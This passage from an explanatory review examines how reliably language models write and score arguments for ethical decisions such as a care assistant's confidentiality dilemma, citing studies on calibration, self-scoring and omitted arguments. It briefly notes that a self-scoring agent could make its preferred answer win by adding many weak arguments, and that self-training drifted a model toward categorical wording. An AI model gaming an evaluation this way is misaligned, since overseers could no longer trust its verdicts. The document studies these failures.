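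The experiments also tested whether the root's final strength works as a probability. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the truth, so lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. GPT-4o mini with direct prompting scored below 0.25 on all three datasets, but Gemma 2 scored between 0.297 and 0.353 on medical claims across all four settings. Its strengths there were worse probability estimates than a constant 0.5, though they would look just as precise to a user.

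Direct prompting seems the sensible default for ethical questions too, mostly because other methods can score an argument by how consistently the model repeats it. If a model writes the health argument in nearly the same way ten times, the argument scores high. The argument that the woman withdrew her consent last month could decide the case, but it might appear only once in ten attempts and score low. Zhou and colleagues also converted the other methods' raw values into scores by ranking them in 20 groups, so an argument's score depended partly on the other arguments in the batch. They suspect this hurt those methods.

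Each setting was run only once, so the results don't show how much a score changes between runs. The accuracy figures depend on an answer key. Correct verdicts are indirect evidence of good scores, because arguments for a false claim should generally score lower than arguments against it. The care case has no answer key, so the winning method there might be the one that best reproduces the model's own opinion.

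### Consistency and agreement with people

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) measured consistency directly in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*. They used 1,271 arguments from ordinary debates on 20 topics, in 13,952 pairs that crowd workers had already judged. Twelve open-weight models, with 7 to 104 billion parameters, chose the better argument in each pair or declared a tie, separately for logic, rhetoric and how well the argument helps to resolve the disagreement. Each model judged every pair three times.

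The models' answers were stable, with labels differing across the three runs in at most 7.75% of cases, but their agreement with people was much weaker. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that saw three human-labelled examples per topic, matched the human choice 52.9% of the time. Random answers matched 35.8% of the time, and always giving the most common answer matched between 46% and 48%. Ocampo and colleagues report a "moderate" Cohen's κ of 0.493 for the best model, but random answers scored 0.286. The rankings they derived from the model's choices did better, correlating at about 0.47 with the human rankings, compared with about 0.1 for always giving the most common answer.

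Part of the disagreement may come from the crowd workers. Only one worker judged each pair, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed.

Two of the models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, tended to prefer whichever argument came second. A scorer that always did so would give the same answer each time a question was repeated, regardless of which argument was stronger. The smaller models were also more stable and less accurate, so a designer who chose a scorer for its consistency could end up with a worse one.

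People find it easier to choose between two arguments than to give each a number, which is why Ocampo and colleagues used pairs. A care assistant could also compare pairs, but with one argument on each side the comparison already decides the verdict, so DF-QuAD would have nothing left to calculate.

### Scorers that rate their own arguments

When Zhou and colleagues used direct prompting, the same model wrote the arguments and scored them. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a system for industrial data in which several AI agents argue about how to classify a record, such as what kind of temperature sensor an obscure label refers to. A human reviewer can reject, change or add arguments before the system stores the decision. In the working version, each agent also scores its own arguments, and Akhtar and Freeman warn that these scores are uncalibrated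 and can vary between runs.

Their formula replaces DF-QuAD with

σ(α) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u = τ(α) + 0.3 · (sum of supporters' strengths) − 0.3 · (sum of attackers' strengths)

The program repeats the calculation ten times because the arguments in these graphs attack each other. An argument with no attackers or supporters has u = τ(α), so its strength ranges from 0.50, when the agent scored it at 0, to 0.73. The care assistant's 0.8 and 0.7 would become 0.69 and 0.67, narrowing the gap from 0.1 to 0.02.

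This makes the verdict less sensitive to noisy scores, since even a large error in a score changes an argument's strength only slightly. It also makes the number of arguments more important, and the researchers point out that adding or removing an argument can matter more than a modest change in its base score. An agent could therefore make its preferred answer win by writing many weak arguments for it, without inflating any scores.

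For one sensor, the two leading answers had margins of 0.045 and 0.044. The screen rescaled these to 1.00 and 0.99, which a reviewer could mistake for high confidence in both, so Akhtar and Freeman recommend showing the raw margins as well. The reviewer settled the near-tie by rejecting an argument that relied only on an abbreviation, which raised one answer's margin to 0.821, and then adding an argument that cited the equipment manual, which raised it to 1.758. Scoring the arguments again would not have helped. In the care case, the equivalent would be finding out which drug the woman takes.

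They also show that, in another example, the repeated calculation is accurate to better than one part in a million. They chose the input scores for illustration, and they say that numerical stability doesn't make a decision valid.

A model that overrates everything it writes does little harm when it wrote both sides, because the error raises both scores. The risk is greater when a person wrote one side. If the model wrote the health argument and the woman's argument is in her own words, a preference for familiar text would count against her. Any self-scoring system could have this preference, and *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, lists it among its limitations.

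### Training on one's own ratings

In that paper, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, on its own judgments of moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that each one contained two duties that nobody could fulfil together. The solver could confirm the conflict but not determine which duty mattered more, so they left that to the model. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the answers in pairs, and the training rewarded those it preferred.

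Before training, the researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments with human ratings, showing each pair in both orders. When the judge chose the same argument both times, it agreed with the human preference in 93.3% of pairs where that preference was strong, but in only 55.0%, close to chance, where it was slight. A larger model, with about 31 billion parameters, did little better on these close pairs, at 57.1%. It was less sensitive to order, though, reversing its choice in 16.6% of close pairs, compared with 35.1% for the smaller judge. Two arguments scored 0.8 and 0.7 are presumably a close pair.

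Training made the model's moral verdicts more consistent. On ambiguous moral scenarios, the share of verdicts that reversed when the two options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The reward favoured words such as "must" and "should" more than any other feature of the writing, and the answers became more categorical. A care assistant with a scorer like this might prefer "the assistant must protect her health" to "she would probably rather keep this private" because the first contains "must". The experiments covered only one size of model, with one training run per version, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

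### Scorers that adopt the speaker's point of view

The same study measured how easily a model takes sides. It used 1,391 everyday advice posts to check whether the model sided with the narrator both when one party told the story and when the other did. The model did so in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% after. The share of posts in which it accepted the writer's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. Adding four carefully chosen examples to the prompt, with no training, reduced reversals on ambiguous scenarios to 2.1% and siding with narrators to 26.8%, but the model then accepted the writer's framing in 29.0% of posts.

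If the background includes the daughter's worried message, a scorer like this could raise the score of the health argument and lower that of the request, the combination of errors that flips a verdict most easily. The woman's account could have the opposite effect. An ArgLLM scorer is less exposed than an adviser who reads the whole story, because it receives only one argument and the statement that the argument supports or attacks. But if the system adds background to the claim, as Freedman and colleagues did for medical questions, the scorer would receive the message too.

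This influence would not show up as noise, because every run would use the same message. To check for it, a provider could have the model score the same arguments twice, once with each person's account as background. A large difference between the scores would be a reason to leave both accounts out.

### Reporting and reducing the uncertainty

The simplest precaution is to show how close the decision was. The root's strength is a poor measure of this because it depends on the formula. Scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give a root of 0.55 under DF-QuAD and 0.505 under quadratic energy, yet the same changes in the scores would reverse both verdicts. The assistant could more clearly report that it would keep the secret if the health score were 0.1 lower, or if each score moved 0.05 toward the other, which a nurse can understand without knowing the formula.

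A system can also give each score as a range. Because DF-QuAD responds predictably on trees, two calculations are enough to find the range of the root's score. The lowest value comes from setting every pro argument to the bottom of its range and every con argument to the top, and the highest value comes from doing the opposite. Ranges of 0.1 on either side of each score give the following results.

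| Graph | Root | Range of the root | Does the verdict hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health 0.8, request 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.65 | no |
| The same, with an objection of 0.5 to the health argument | 0.35 | 0.24 to 0.47 | yes, do not tell |

This is a good use of the formal guarantees, since nobody could work out such limits for a chatbot's answer. The weak point is the width of the ranges. Ten repeated scores would show how much the model varies, but not whether it consistently overrates medical risks. A range can also only cover errors in arguments already in the graph, so a missing argument could still change the answer.

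Repeated sampling reduces random variation. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging five scores for each argument cuts the chance of a flip from 24% to about 6%, and averaging ten cuts it to about 1%. A majority vote over five complete runs only cuts it to about 9%, because a vote ignores how close each run was. Averaging is worthwhile because it makes the assistant more likely to treat the woman the same way on Monday and Thursday, but it can't correct a bias that appears in every run. Varying the wording and the background between runs is therefore better than sending an identical prompt ten times.

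Finally, the system can decline to decide when the result is close. Suppose it gives no verdict unless the root is at least 0.1 away from 0.5. With the same errors, the chance of a verdict to keep the secret falls from 24% to about 2%. But the system reaches the verdict to tell the daughter in only 24% of runs, and in the other 74% it gives no verdict and has to do something else.

If a care assistant does nothing, it keeps the secret for now and can still disclose it later. Asking a person for help may not be neutral, because the reviewer learns about the missed tablets, so the reviewer should be someone already entitled to see the care record. The provider also has to choose the width of the band, and a wide band sends most cases to staff.

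Abstaining prevents errors in close cases but not confident mistakes. If the scorer's ratings reflect the daughter's view of the situation, with 0.9 for the health argument and 0.4 for the request, the root is 0.75. That is well outside any reasonable abstention band, so the assistant tells her.

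## Missing and one-sided arguments

A verdict can also be wrong when every score in the graph is accurate, because the model left out an argument that would have changed it. Suppose the model doesn't mention that being reported will make the woman hide further lapses. A reader who sees a health risk scored at 0.9 can object that the number is too high, but nothing in the graph shows that an argument is missing. The graph would look the same if the woman were certain never to hide anything.

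Under DF-QuAD, omitting an attacker has the same effect on the root as scoring it 0. A reviewer would probably question a score of 0 but not notice that the argument was missing. Score ranges and repeated scoring can't reveal the omission either. The explanation also remains faithful by construction, since the formula didn't use the missing argument.

### How strong a missing argument has to be

Take a neutral root with combined support s and combined attack a, where s is larger and the verdict is to tell the daughter. If the model left out an attacker of the root with strength m, the combined attack should have been

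1 − (1 − a)(1 − m) = a + m(1 − a)

The root falls below 0.5 when this exceeds s, which happens when

m > (s − a) / (1 − a)

With the health risk at 0.8 and the request for confidence at 0.7, the threshold is 0.1 / 0.3, or one third. If the argument about hiding lapses should have a strength of 0.4, the combined attack is 0.82 and the root is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.82) = 0.49, so the assistant keeps the secret. Without that argument, the root was 0.55 and the assistant disclosed the secret.

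One third is a low threshold. If the care assistant's model gives scores as high as the model Alfano and colleagues tested, which averaged 0.83, almost any reason it leaves out on the losing side could have reversed the verdict. Two missing reasons of 0.2 each would also be enough, because they combine to 0.36.

The table shows how the threshold varies when there is at most one argument on each side.

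| Support | Attack | Threshold under DF-QuAD | Threshold under quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | none | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Under DF-QuAD, each extra attacker adds less when the attack is already strong, so a verdict based on strong arguments is harder to overturn than one based on weak arguments with the same gap between support and attack. The quadratic energy model adds the strengths, so a missing attacker overturns the verdict if its strength exceeds the gap.

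The threshold also depends on where the missing argument belongs. An objection to the health argument reverses the same verdict if it scores more than 0.125, so omitting a rebuttal can change the verdict when omitting a reason of the same strength would not.

Omissions on both sides can cancel out. Suppose the model also left out a supporter of strength 0.4, "her daughter could help her restart the tablets". With both arguments restored, the support is 0.88, the attack is 0.82 and the root is 0.53, so the assistant tells the daughter after all. In a single layer with a neutral root, restoring missing arguments of equal strength on both sides shrinks the gap but never changes which side is ahead. A system can therefore leave out many arguments and still reach the verdict of the full graph, as long as it doesn't leave out more on one side.

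### What can be missing

Several different things can be absent from the care graph:

- A reason for or against the root claim, such as the point about hiding lapses.
- A rebuttal of an argument that is in the graph, such as "two missed doses of this drug carry little risk".
- A value. If no argument appeals to the woman's trust in the assistant, an audience that ranks trust first gets the same verdict as one that doesn't care about it.
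- An affected person. If the woman looks after her grandson in the afternoons, a sudden illness could endanger him too.
- An option. The assistant could ask the woman why she stopped taking the tablets, or tell her nurse.

A missing option is hard to repair inside the graph. Someone could add "her nurse could deal with this" as an attack on the root, but if the attack succeeds, the assistant keeps quiet and nobody calls the nurse. Each option needs its own root claim, as in ArgEval.

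There is little evidence on how often models miss options. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) propose that a moral assistant should list the relevant actions and their probable consequences, work out what each abstract value requires in the situation, and check the consequences against those requirements. They assume that models can already list actions and consequences, so their benchmark doesn't test whether models leave out an option or an affected person.

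It does test whether models can derive a requirement from a value. When 18 open-weight models wrote their own reasoning, 17 did worse at this than at checking consequences against a requirement. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, succeeded 70% of the time at deriving requirements and 97% of the time at checking consequences. These figures are rough because the trained classifier that graded the models was right only about 75% of the time. Still, a model could name loyalty as a value and miss that loyalty gives the assistant a reason to keep quiet.

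### Asking for one argument on each side

Requiring arguments on both sides, as a depth-1 ArgLLM does, may not prevent one-sidedness, because a graph with one argument on each side looks balanced even when the reasons aren't.

Suppose the woman has collapsed, and the root claim is "the assistant should call an ambulance". When asked for an attack, the model might write "she dislikes hospitals". It could answer "N/A", but the debater prompt discourages that. The scorer rates the attack without seeing the other side and might give it a moderate 0.5. If the supporting argument scores 0.95, the root claim scores 0.725. The verdict is right, but a user looking at the screen would see what looks like a real dispute when there is hardly any.

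The same prompt can also make a strong side look weak. Suppose there is one reason for telling the daughter, scored 0.6, and four separate reasons for secrecy, scored 0.5 each. With one slot per side, the root is 0.55 and the assistant tells her. With all the reasons included, the combined attack is about 0.94 and the root is 0.33. The rule meant to ensure balance caused the omission. A designer can find this fault by reading the prompt, but inspecting the design won't reveal an argument the model failed to think of.

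Letting the number of arguments vary would remove the forced balance. The system would then have to merge arguments that differ only in wording, and it would depend on the model to produce the reasons that matter.

### Which arguments models produce

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same public questions. The human essays were 1,039 responses to 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 responses to 61 *Boston Review* forums. Models from five developers wrote 23,381 essays. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

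In the *Times* debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique among the human responses to the same question. When the researchers gave the models only the question and took one representative argument from each, 3.4% were unique among the models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced essentially the same argument, that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument, and others wrote about advertising, religious ritual or differences between cultures.

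The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because editors invited the human writers and may have picked people who would disagree. The researchers' other experiment is more relevant to argument graphs. They told each model to write a set of essays that varied as widely as possible, then counted how many of the distinct human arguments appeared in the set. A typical model produced only 50–55% of them.

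Pooling all five models raised this to 73.9%. Together, the models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those made by just one person. Between 40% and 52% of each model's varied arguments matched nothing in the human essays. So asking for more arguments brings in new ones, but often not the ones that people had raised.

The models also relied more on general and hedged points, while people more often cited a specific case or a concrete measure. For the care case, a model seems likely to write that respecting autonomy builds trust, and less likely to write that the woman fears her daughter will move her into a nursing home. The second point may decide the matter for her, and it would probably appear only once in any collection of arguments.

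Even when a model does write an unusual argument, an automated evaluator may score it badly. Kim and colleagues ran six automated evaluators, including a language model that judged argument quality, on essays from debates that had both common and unique main arguments. The evaluators favoured the common arguments in 59–75% of the debates, depending on the evaluator and on whether people or models had written the essays. The study didn't measure whether the arguments were good or accurate, so some of the unusual ones may have been worse. But if the preference is for familiarity, the care assistant would underrate the points it is least likely to produce.

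### Values, rebuttals and summaries

Models seem less prone to leave out broad values. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared one human debate on each of 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions with debates generated by five systems, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. An automated labeller divided each argument's weight among Schwartz's ten values, and a value counted as present if it received at least 5% of a debate's total weight. The human debates contained 4.9 values on average, and the generated ones 5.4 to 5.6.

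The generated debates were less focused than the human ones, especially within a single speech. In a blind evaluation, 120 judges from university debating teams rated the human debates highest for focus and preferred them on focus in 74% of direct comparisons. On average, about one of the three most prominent values in a human debate was missing from the top three in the matching generated debate.

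So a model may mention the right value but say little about it. A count of ten broad values also can't show whether a narrower concern, such as confidentiality, is present. Competitive debaters argue about public questions and don't know the people affected, so their debates are a weak guide to what a model would omit about this woman.

Rebuttals show a clearer gap, at least of one kind. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, collected 97 exchanges from US presidential debates in which one candidate attacked the other's character. They gave the attacks to five models and sorted the replies into three types. Suppose someone argues in the care case that the woman "has seemed confused lately". The replies could be:

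- a rebuttal, which disputes the claim: "she passed a memory test last week";
- an undercutter, which disputes what follows from it: "a bad afternoon doesn't make her unable to decide this";
- a counterattack on the speaker's credibility: "her daughter says this whenever they disagree".

| Who replied | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
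| Models playing the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

Models differed widely around these averages. As generic debaters, GPT 4.1 mini counterattacked in 3% of cases and Gemini 3.0 Pro in 24%. Gajewska and colleagues attribute the low rates to safety training, but they didn't test that explanation. Presidential candidates have reasons to insult each other that a care assistant lacks, so matching their rate is not obviously desirable. But if the only evidence of confusion comes from the daughter, it is fair to question her reliability, and a model that doesn't leaves her claim stronger than it should be.

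Summaries can also lose arguments that people made, and the summaries of parliamentary debates that Cunningham and colleagues tested often left out arguments from the opposing side. Two Claude models each summarised two debates, and the researchers checked whether each provision's strength stayed on the same side of 0.5 as in the full debate. It did so for only 19–53% of provisions, depending on the debate and the model. In one full debate, four provisions ended at 0.50, with both sides evenly matched, but they rose to 0.90 in the smaller model's summary.

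That test counts even a move from 0.49 to 0.51 as a failure. A second test checked whether the strength stayed within 0.1 of the original, so it ignored such small changes but counted large ones, even on the same side of 0.5. The share of provisions that passed ranged from none to 52%. The model that labelled the links made many mistakes, so some of the change may come from the labelling. Even so, all four summaries scored between 0.82 and 0.84 on BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning. A provider who used a measure like that to check summaries of the woman's conversations wouldn't notice that her objections were missing.

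### The wording of the question

In research on moral advice, "omission" can also refer to omission bias, a preference for doing nothing regardless of the outcome, rather than to leaving out arguments. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias in eight models using 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The friend waits for an instruction to do so in the first version and will do so unless stopped in the second. A model that does not intervene in either version lets the deer live in the first and die in the second.

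The models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but showed the opposite bias, choosing to intervene in both versions 23% of the time. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which models playing different ethical schools disagreed. The average rate was about 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample from the full set.

In an equivalent version of the care case, the provider sends the daughter a weekly report that lists missed doses unless the assistant removes them. The assistant must now decide whether to remove the entry. A model that tends to choose inaction would leave it in and so reveal the secret, which it would have kept under the original arrangement.

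The models in the experiment answered yes or no without giving arguments, so their answers don't show that the same bias affects argument graphs. A provider could test for it by having the system build a graph for each arrangement. Some differences between the graphs would be legitimate, because breaking a promise and failing to prevent a disclosure may not be equally serious. But if "being reported will make her hide further lapses" appears in only one graph, the model has left a relevant argument out of the other.

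### Whether a graph can be complete

A useful definition of a complete graph would require only the arguments that could change the verdict, because no graph could contain every argument that anyone might make. To apply this definition, however, someone would already need a list of the arguments that the model missed.

Ethical questions are also difficult because people disagree about what counts as a reason. Some would say the daughter's peace of mind is a weak reason to tell her, while others would say it has no bearing on a competent adult's medical privacy. The two groups would disagree about whether a graph that omits it is incomplete. When a system checks a factual claim, researchers can at least use the answer key to see whether its omissions led to a wrong verdict.

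A practical alternative is to define completeness relative to a list written by qualified people. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, meant to cover all the important considerations, and a second expert reviewed each list. A model's reasoning gains points for each criterion it meets, weighted by importance, and loses points for things the experts thought it should avoid.

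One test of these lists suggests that people can agree on what an answer should cover even when they disagree on the answer. Experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sides' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could be due to chance.

Models' lists of considerations also have gaps. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write criteria for dilemmas, as experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84–89% of the experts' criteria, while the same models' analyses of the dilemmas met only 68–72%. So a model can often supply a consideration that its ordinary answer leaves out, and a designer could ask it for a list of considerations before asking for arguments.

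These figures are an imperfect measure of missing arguments. Only 39% of MoReBench's criteria are about identifying considerations, and the rest concern things like clear reasoning and useful advice. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81%, which suggests that many criteria are easy to guess or the automated scoring was lenient.

Zhu and Lazar then counted the points that appeared on only one side, using the 100 dilemmas where the experts' lists seemed to contain the most points that models lacked. Across 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the models had and 2,542 that only the experts had. On average, each model's list for each dilemma lacked about two of the experts' points and added about five. Some of the additions may be trivial, since the count doesn't measure importance. But a care provider that used an expert list as its standard would probably penalise some good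 arguments for not being on it.

### Tests that fall short of completeness

A reviewer or a model can use Atkinson and Bench-Capon's critical questions to look for missing arguments. Here are some of the questions, applied to the argument that telling the daughter would get her mother to take the tablets again.

| Question | What it could bring up |
|---|---|
| Are the circumstances as described? | Her doctor may have told her to stop the tablets |
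| Would the action have the stated result? | She may refuse them whatever her daughter says |
| Is there another way to reach the goal? | Her nurse could visit |
| Would a side effect harm the same value? | She may hide further lapses, which endangers her health |
| Would it harm another value? | She may stop trusting the assistant |

Answering the questions recovers the missing reason from the start of this section, along with an option and a value. None of the five directly asks who else is affected, so the answers could still leave out the grandson. The questions also fit some reasons awkwardly. If the assistant promised to keep the woman's confidence, the promise matters because the assistant made it, not because keeping it serves a further goal. A model that overlooked a point when writing arguments may also overlook it when answering the questions.

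A provider could also compare the model's arguments with human ones by taking anonymised past cases, asking nurses, residents and relatives to write down what they think matters, and counting how many of their points the system produces. Such a count can favour longer answers. MoReBench shows that these meet more criteria simply by containing more, so it also reports a length-corrected score. Penalising padding is more important in an argument graph, because under DF-QuAD every extra argument shifts the verdict.

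Which points are missing is also more informative than the total share covered. A system that produces nine of ten human points still reaches the opposite verdict on the care case if the missing point is a reason for secrecy with a strength of 0.4. It would be better to report coverage separately for each side, and to add the missing points to the graph to see how often the verdict changes.

Neither human lists nor critical questions are necessary for the simplest test, which is to keep asking the model for arguments and see whether the verdict settles. In the care case, successive rounds might go like this:

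| Argument added | Combined support | Combined attack | Root | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | tell |
| She will hide further lapses (attack, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.49 | do not tell |
| Her daughter could help her restart (support, 0.4) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.53 | tell |
| Her nurse already knows (attack, 0.3) | 0.88 | 0.874 | 0.503 | tell |

The verdict is the same in the last two rounds, so a system that stops once a verdict has held for a round would stop here. But a further attacker now needs a strength of only about 0.05 (0.006 / 0.126) to reverse the verdict, so almost any new reason for secrecy would do so. The root's strength changes less as arguments accumulate, because the combined strengths of the attackers and of the supporters both approach 1 under DF-QuAD, and this can make the answer look settled. A system should therefore show the threshold next to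 the verdict in words a nurse can act on, such as "One more reason against telling her, even a weak one, would change this."

Repeated generation can also give a rough estimate of how many arguments are still missing, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two separate runs each produce six reasons for secrecy, and four appear in both. The estimated total is 6 × 6 / 4 = 9, and the two runs have found eight different reasons, so about one is still missing. The method assumes that every reason is equally likely to turn up. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that common arguments turn up far more reliably than rare ones, in which case the estimate is too low.

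It also estimates only how many reasons this model would eventually write. If the woman has told nobody that she is afraid of being moved into a nursing home, no number of runs will reliably produce an argument based on that fear, and the assistant would have to ask her.

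## Whether formal evaluation makes decisions more accurate

An argument graph that omits the woman's fear of a nursing home could still lead to better decisions than asking the language model directly whether to tell her daughter. Several experiments have compared argument graphs with direct answers, but mostly on factual claims and debates, where researchers can check the results against recorded answers.

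### The first ArgLLM experiments

Freedman and colleagues called their three datasets TruthfulClaim (common misconceptions), StrategyClaim (reasoning puzzles) and MedClaim (medical board questions). They used language models to turn each question and answer into a true or false statement, and corrected the statements by hand. Each test set had 250 true and 250 false claims, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

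The ArgLLM experiments covered seven models from 2023 and 2024, including Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, with an extra test of the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims. Each model judged the claims in three ordinary ways: answering "true" or "false", giving a percentage of confidence in the claim, and reasoning in writing before answering. The ArgLLM had four variants, with a depth of 1 or 2 and a starting score for the root of either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own score. The middle column of the table averages the published accuracies over the seven models and three datasets.

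| Method | Seven models, all claims | GPT-4o, medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 66.4% | 85% |
| Confidence estimate | 65.7% | 82% |
| Written reasoning | 68.1% | 85% |
| ArgLLM, neutral root, depth 1 | 60.4% | 74% |
| ArgLLM, neutral root, depth 2 | 61.6% | 76% |
| ArgLLM, model-scored root, depth 1 | 66.0% | 83% |
| ArgLLM, model-scored root, depth 2 | 65.4% | 80% |

When the verdict depended only on the arguments, accuracy fell. With a neutral root at depth 1, GPT-4o scored 11 points lower than when asked directly, which is about 55 more wrong answers out of 500. Letting the model score the root raised accuracy to 83%, but GPT-4o's confidence estimate was right 82% of the time without any arguments. The smaller models showed the same pattern, at 66.0% with arguments and 65.7% without. The arguments therefore seem to have added very little to the model's initial opinion.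 But compared with the confidence estimate, Mixtral gained four points on misconceptions at depth 1, and Mistral lost four on medical claims.

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as written reasoning and also give explanations that people can contest. That is fair for the variants in which the model scores the root claim, but no argument supports that starting score. The variants that start the root at a neutral score give better explanations but are less accurate.

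They take the GPT-4o result as a sign that even powerful models have limited ability to write and score arguments without special training. The scoring procedure may also contribute. A model can usually find a plausible argument for a false claim, and because it scores each argument separately, it may rate both sides equally. The system treats these ties as "false", which is effectively a guess.

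For the care case, this suggests keeping factual questions out of the argument-writing step where possible. If the provider wants to know whether two missed doses of a particular drug are dangerous, asking the model directly is probably more reliable than building a small graph about it, and asking a pharmacist more reliable still. The answer can then set the score of the health argument. The results are weaker evidence that a neutral root is worse for the ethical question itself, because they don't show that the model's initial opinion is any good on that question.

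### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues tested much newer models on 2,186 cases from six collections of debates and discussions. Depending on the collection, the system had to predict whether a forum reply changed someone's mind, who won an online debate, who won a debate in Chinese, which side of a live debate gained more audience support, whether the petitioner won at the US Supreme Court, or what Wikipedia editors decided about a page. The researchers removed any statement of the outcome from the texts.

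DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the arguments. In the researchers' own method, which generates arguments from each speaker's point of view, the root's base score came from Perplexity Decider, a decision model that returns scores for fixed answer options instead of writing text.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, depth 1 | 65.69% |
| ArgLLM, depth 2 | 64.64% |
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38% |
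| DeepSeek, written reasoning | 75.62% |
| DeepSeek, majority vote of five answers | 76.44% |
| Decider, direct answer | 76.99% |
| Han and colleagues' method, depth 2 | 78.41% |

The original ArgLLM did about nine points worse than simply asking the model. It ran with a neutral root and without the Decider's help, so the comparison with the last row isn't even. Han and colleagues also tested reduced versions of their own method:

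- With a neutral root, accuracy fell by 3.66 points to 74.75%. That is only about eight more correct predictions than DeepSeek's direct answers.
- With one score covering both an argument's truth and its relevance, instead of two, it fell by 1.69 points to 76.72%.
- With both changes, it fell to 72.37%.

The last version scores arguments much as an ArgLLM does but still beats it by almost eight points. The most obvious remaining difference is that this version writes arguments from each speaker's point of view. A care assistant might likewise do better with arguments based on what the woman and her doctor have said than with reasons a model comes up with itself.

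The full method beat the Decider's direct answers by 1.42 points, or 31 cases. Judging by the accuracies on the separate collections, 22 of those 31 came from the Supreme Court collection. On that collection, a majority vote of DeepSeek's direct answers scored 83.6%, and the argument method scored 81.0%. A model may also remember some rulings from its training text, even with the outcomes removed from the transcripts. On the live debates, which include motions such as whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the method and the Decider both scored 60.0%, and the ArgLLM scored 48.6% at depth 2.

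These live debates are probably the closest of the six to ethical decisions, since many people disagree about such motions even when they agree on the facts. But the recorded answer is the side that won over more of the audience. A system could predict this perfectly by learning what audiences find persuasive, and that would not help the assistant decide whether to reveal the woman's secret.

### What the formula contributed

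The best evidence for the formal step is the earlier result that DF-QuAD (78.41%) beat a language model that read the same scored graph (75.07%). The language model did worse than the Decider alone, even though it also received the Decider's score for the root. DF-QuAD keeps the Decider's answer unless the arguments on one side are stronger by a large enough margin, which may explain much of its advantage. When the root started at a neutral score instead, DF-QuAD scored 74.75%, slightly below the language model, which still had the Decider's answer.

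A fairer comparison suggests that the formula helps. Counting how many speakers supported each side gave 71.82%, about three points less than DF-QuAD with a neutral root, so scores and replies seem to carry some information that a vote count loses.

The benefit depended on how confident the Decider was initially. In cases where it was at least 80% confident, the argument method corrected 25 of its errors and introduced 33 new ones, a difference that could be chance. The opposing arguments must lead by at least 0.375 to overturn a starting score of 0.8, so the method changed these answers only when the arguments looked strongly one-sided. The reported figures imply that this group had about 1,270 cases. In the other 900 or so, the method gained 39 correct answers, or about four percentage points.

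A designer could therefore build a graph only when the direct answer is uncertain, which would save computing and avoid some errors. With a care assistant, however, the family would have no graph to examine for the confident decisions. This approach would also rely on the model's confidence about a moral claim, and these experiments only show how useful confidence is for predicting a recorded outcome.

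### Checking claims against documents

Grounded semantics had much less effect in Han and colleagues' other method, which checks claims against retrieved documents. It accepted every retrieved item in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. The table shows accuracy with ten retrieved items per claim. ArgRAG is an earlier system that builds a QBAF from the documents, and Han and colleagues ran it with every base score set to 0.5.

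| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek without documents | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek with documents | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| Grounded semantics for every claim | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Grounded semantics only when it rejects an item | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

Using the formal step only when it rejected something never did worse than the plain model with documents, but the gain on CONFACT was 0.17 points, or about one question. The largest gain with ten items was 2.5 points, on AVeriTeC. ArgRAG did worse than the plain model with documents on all three datasets, by up to 16 points.

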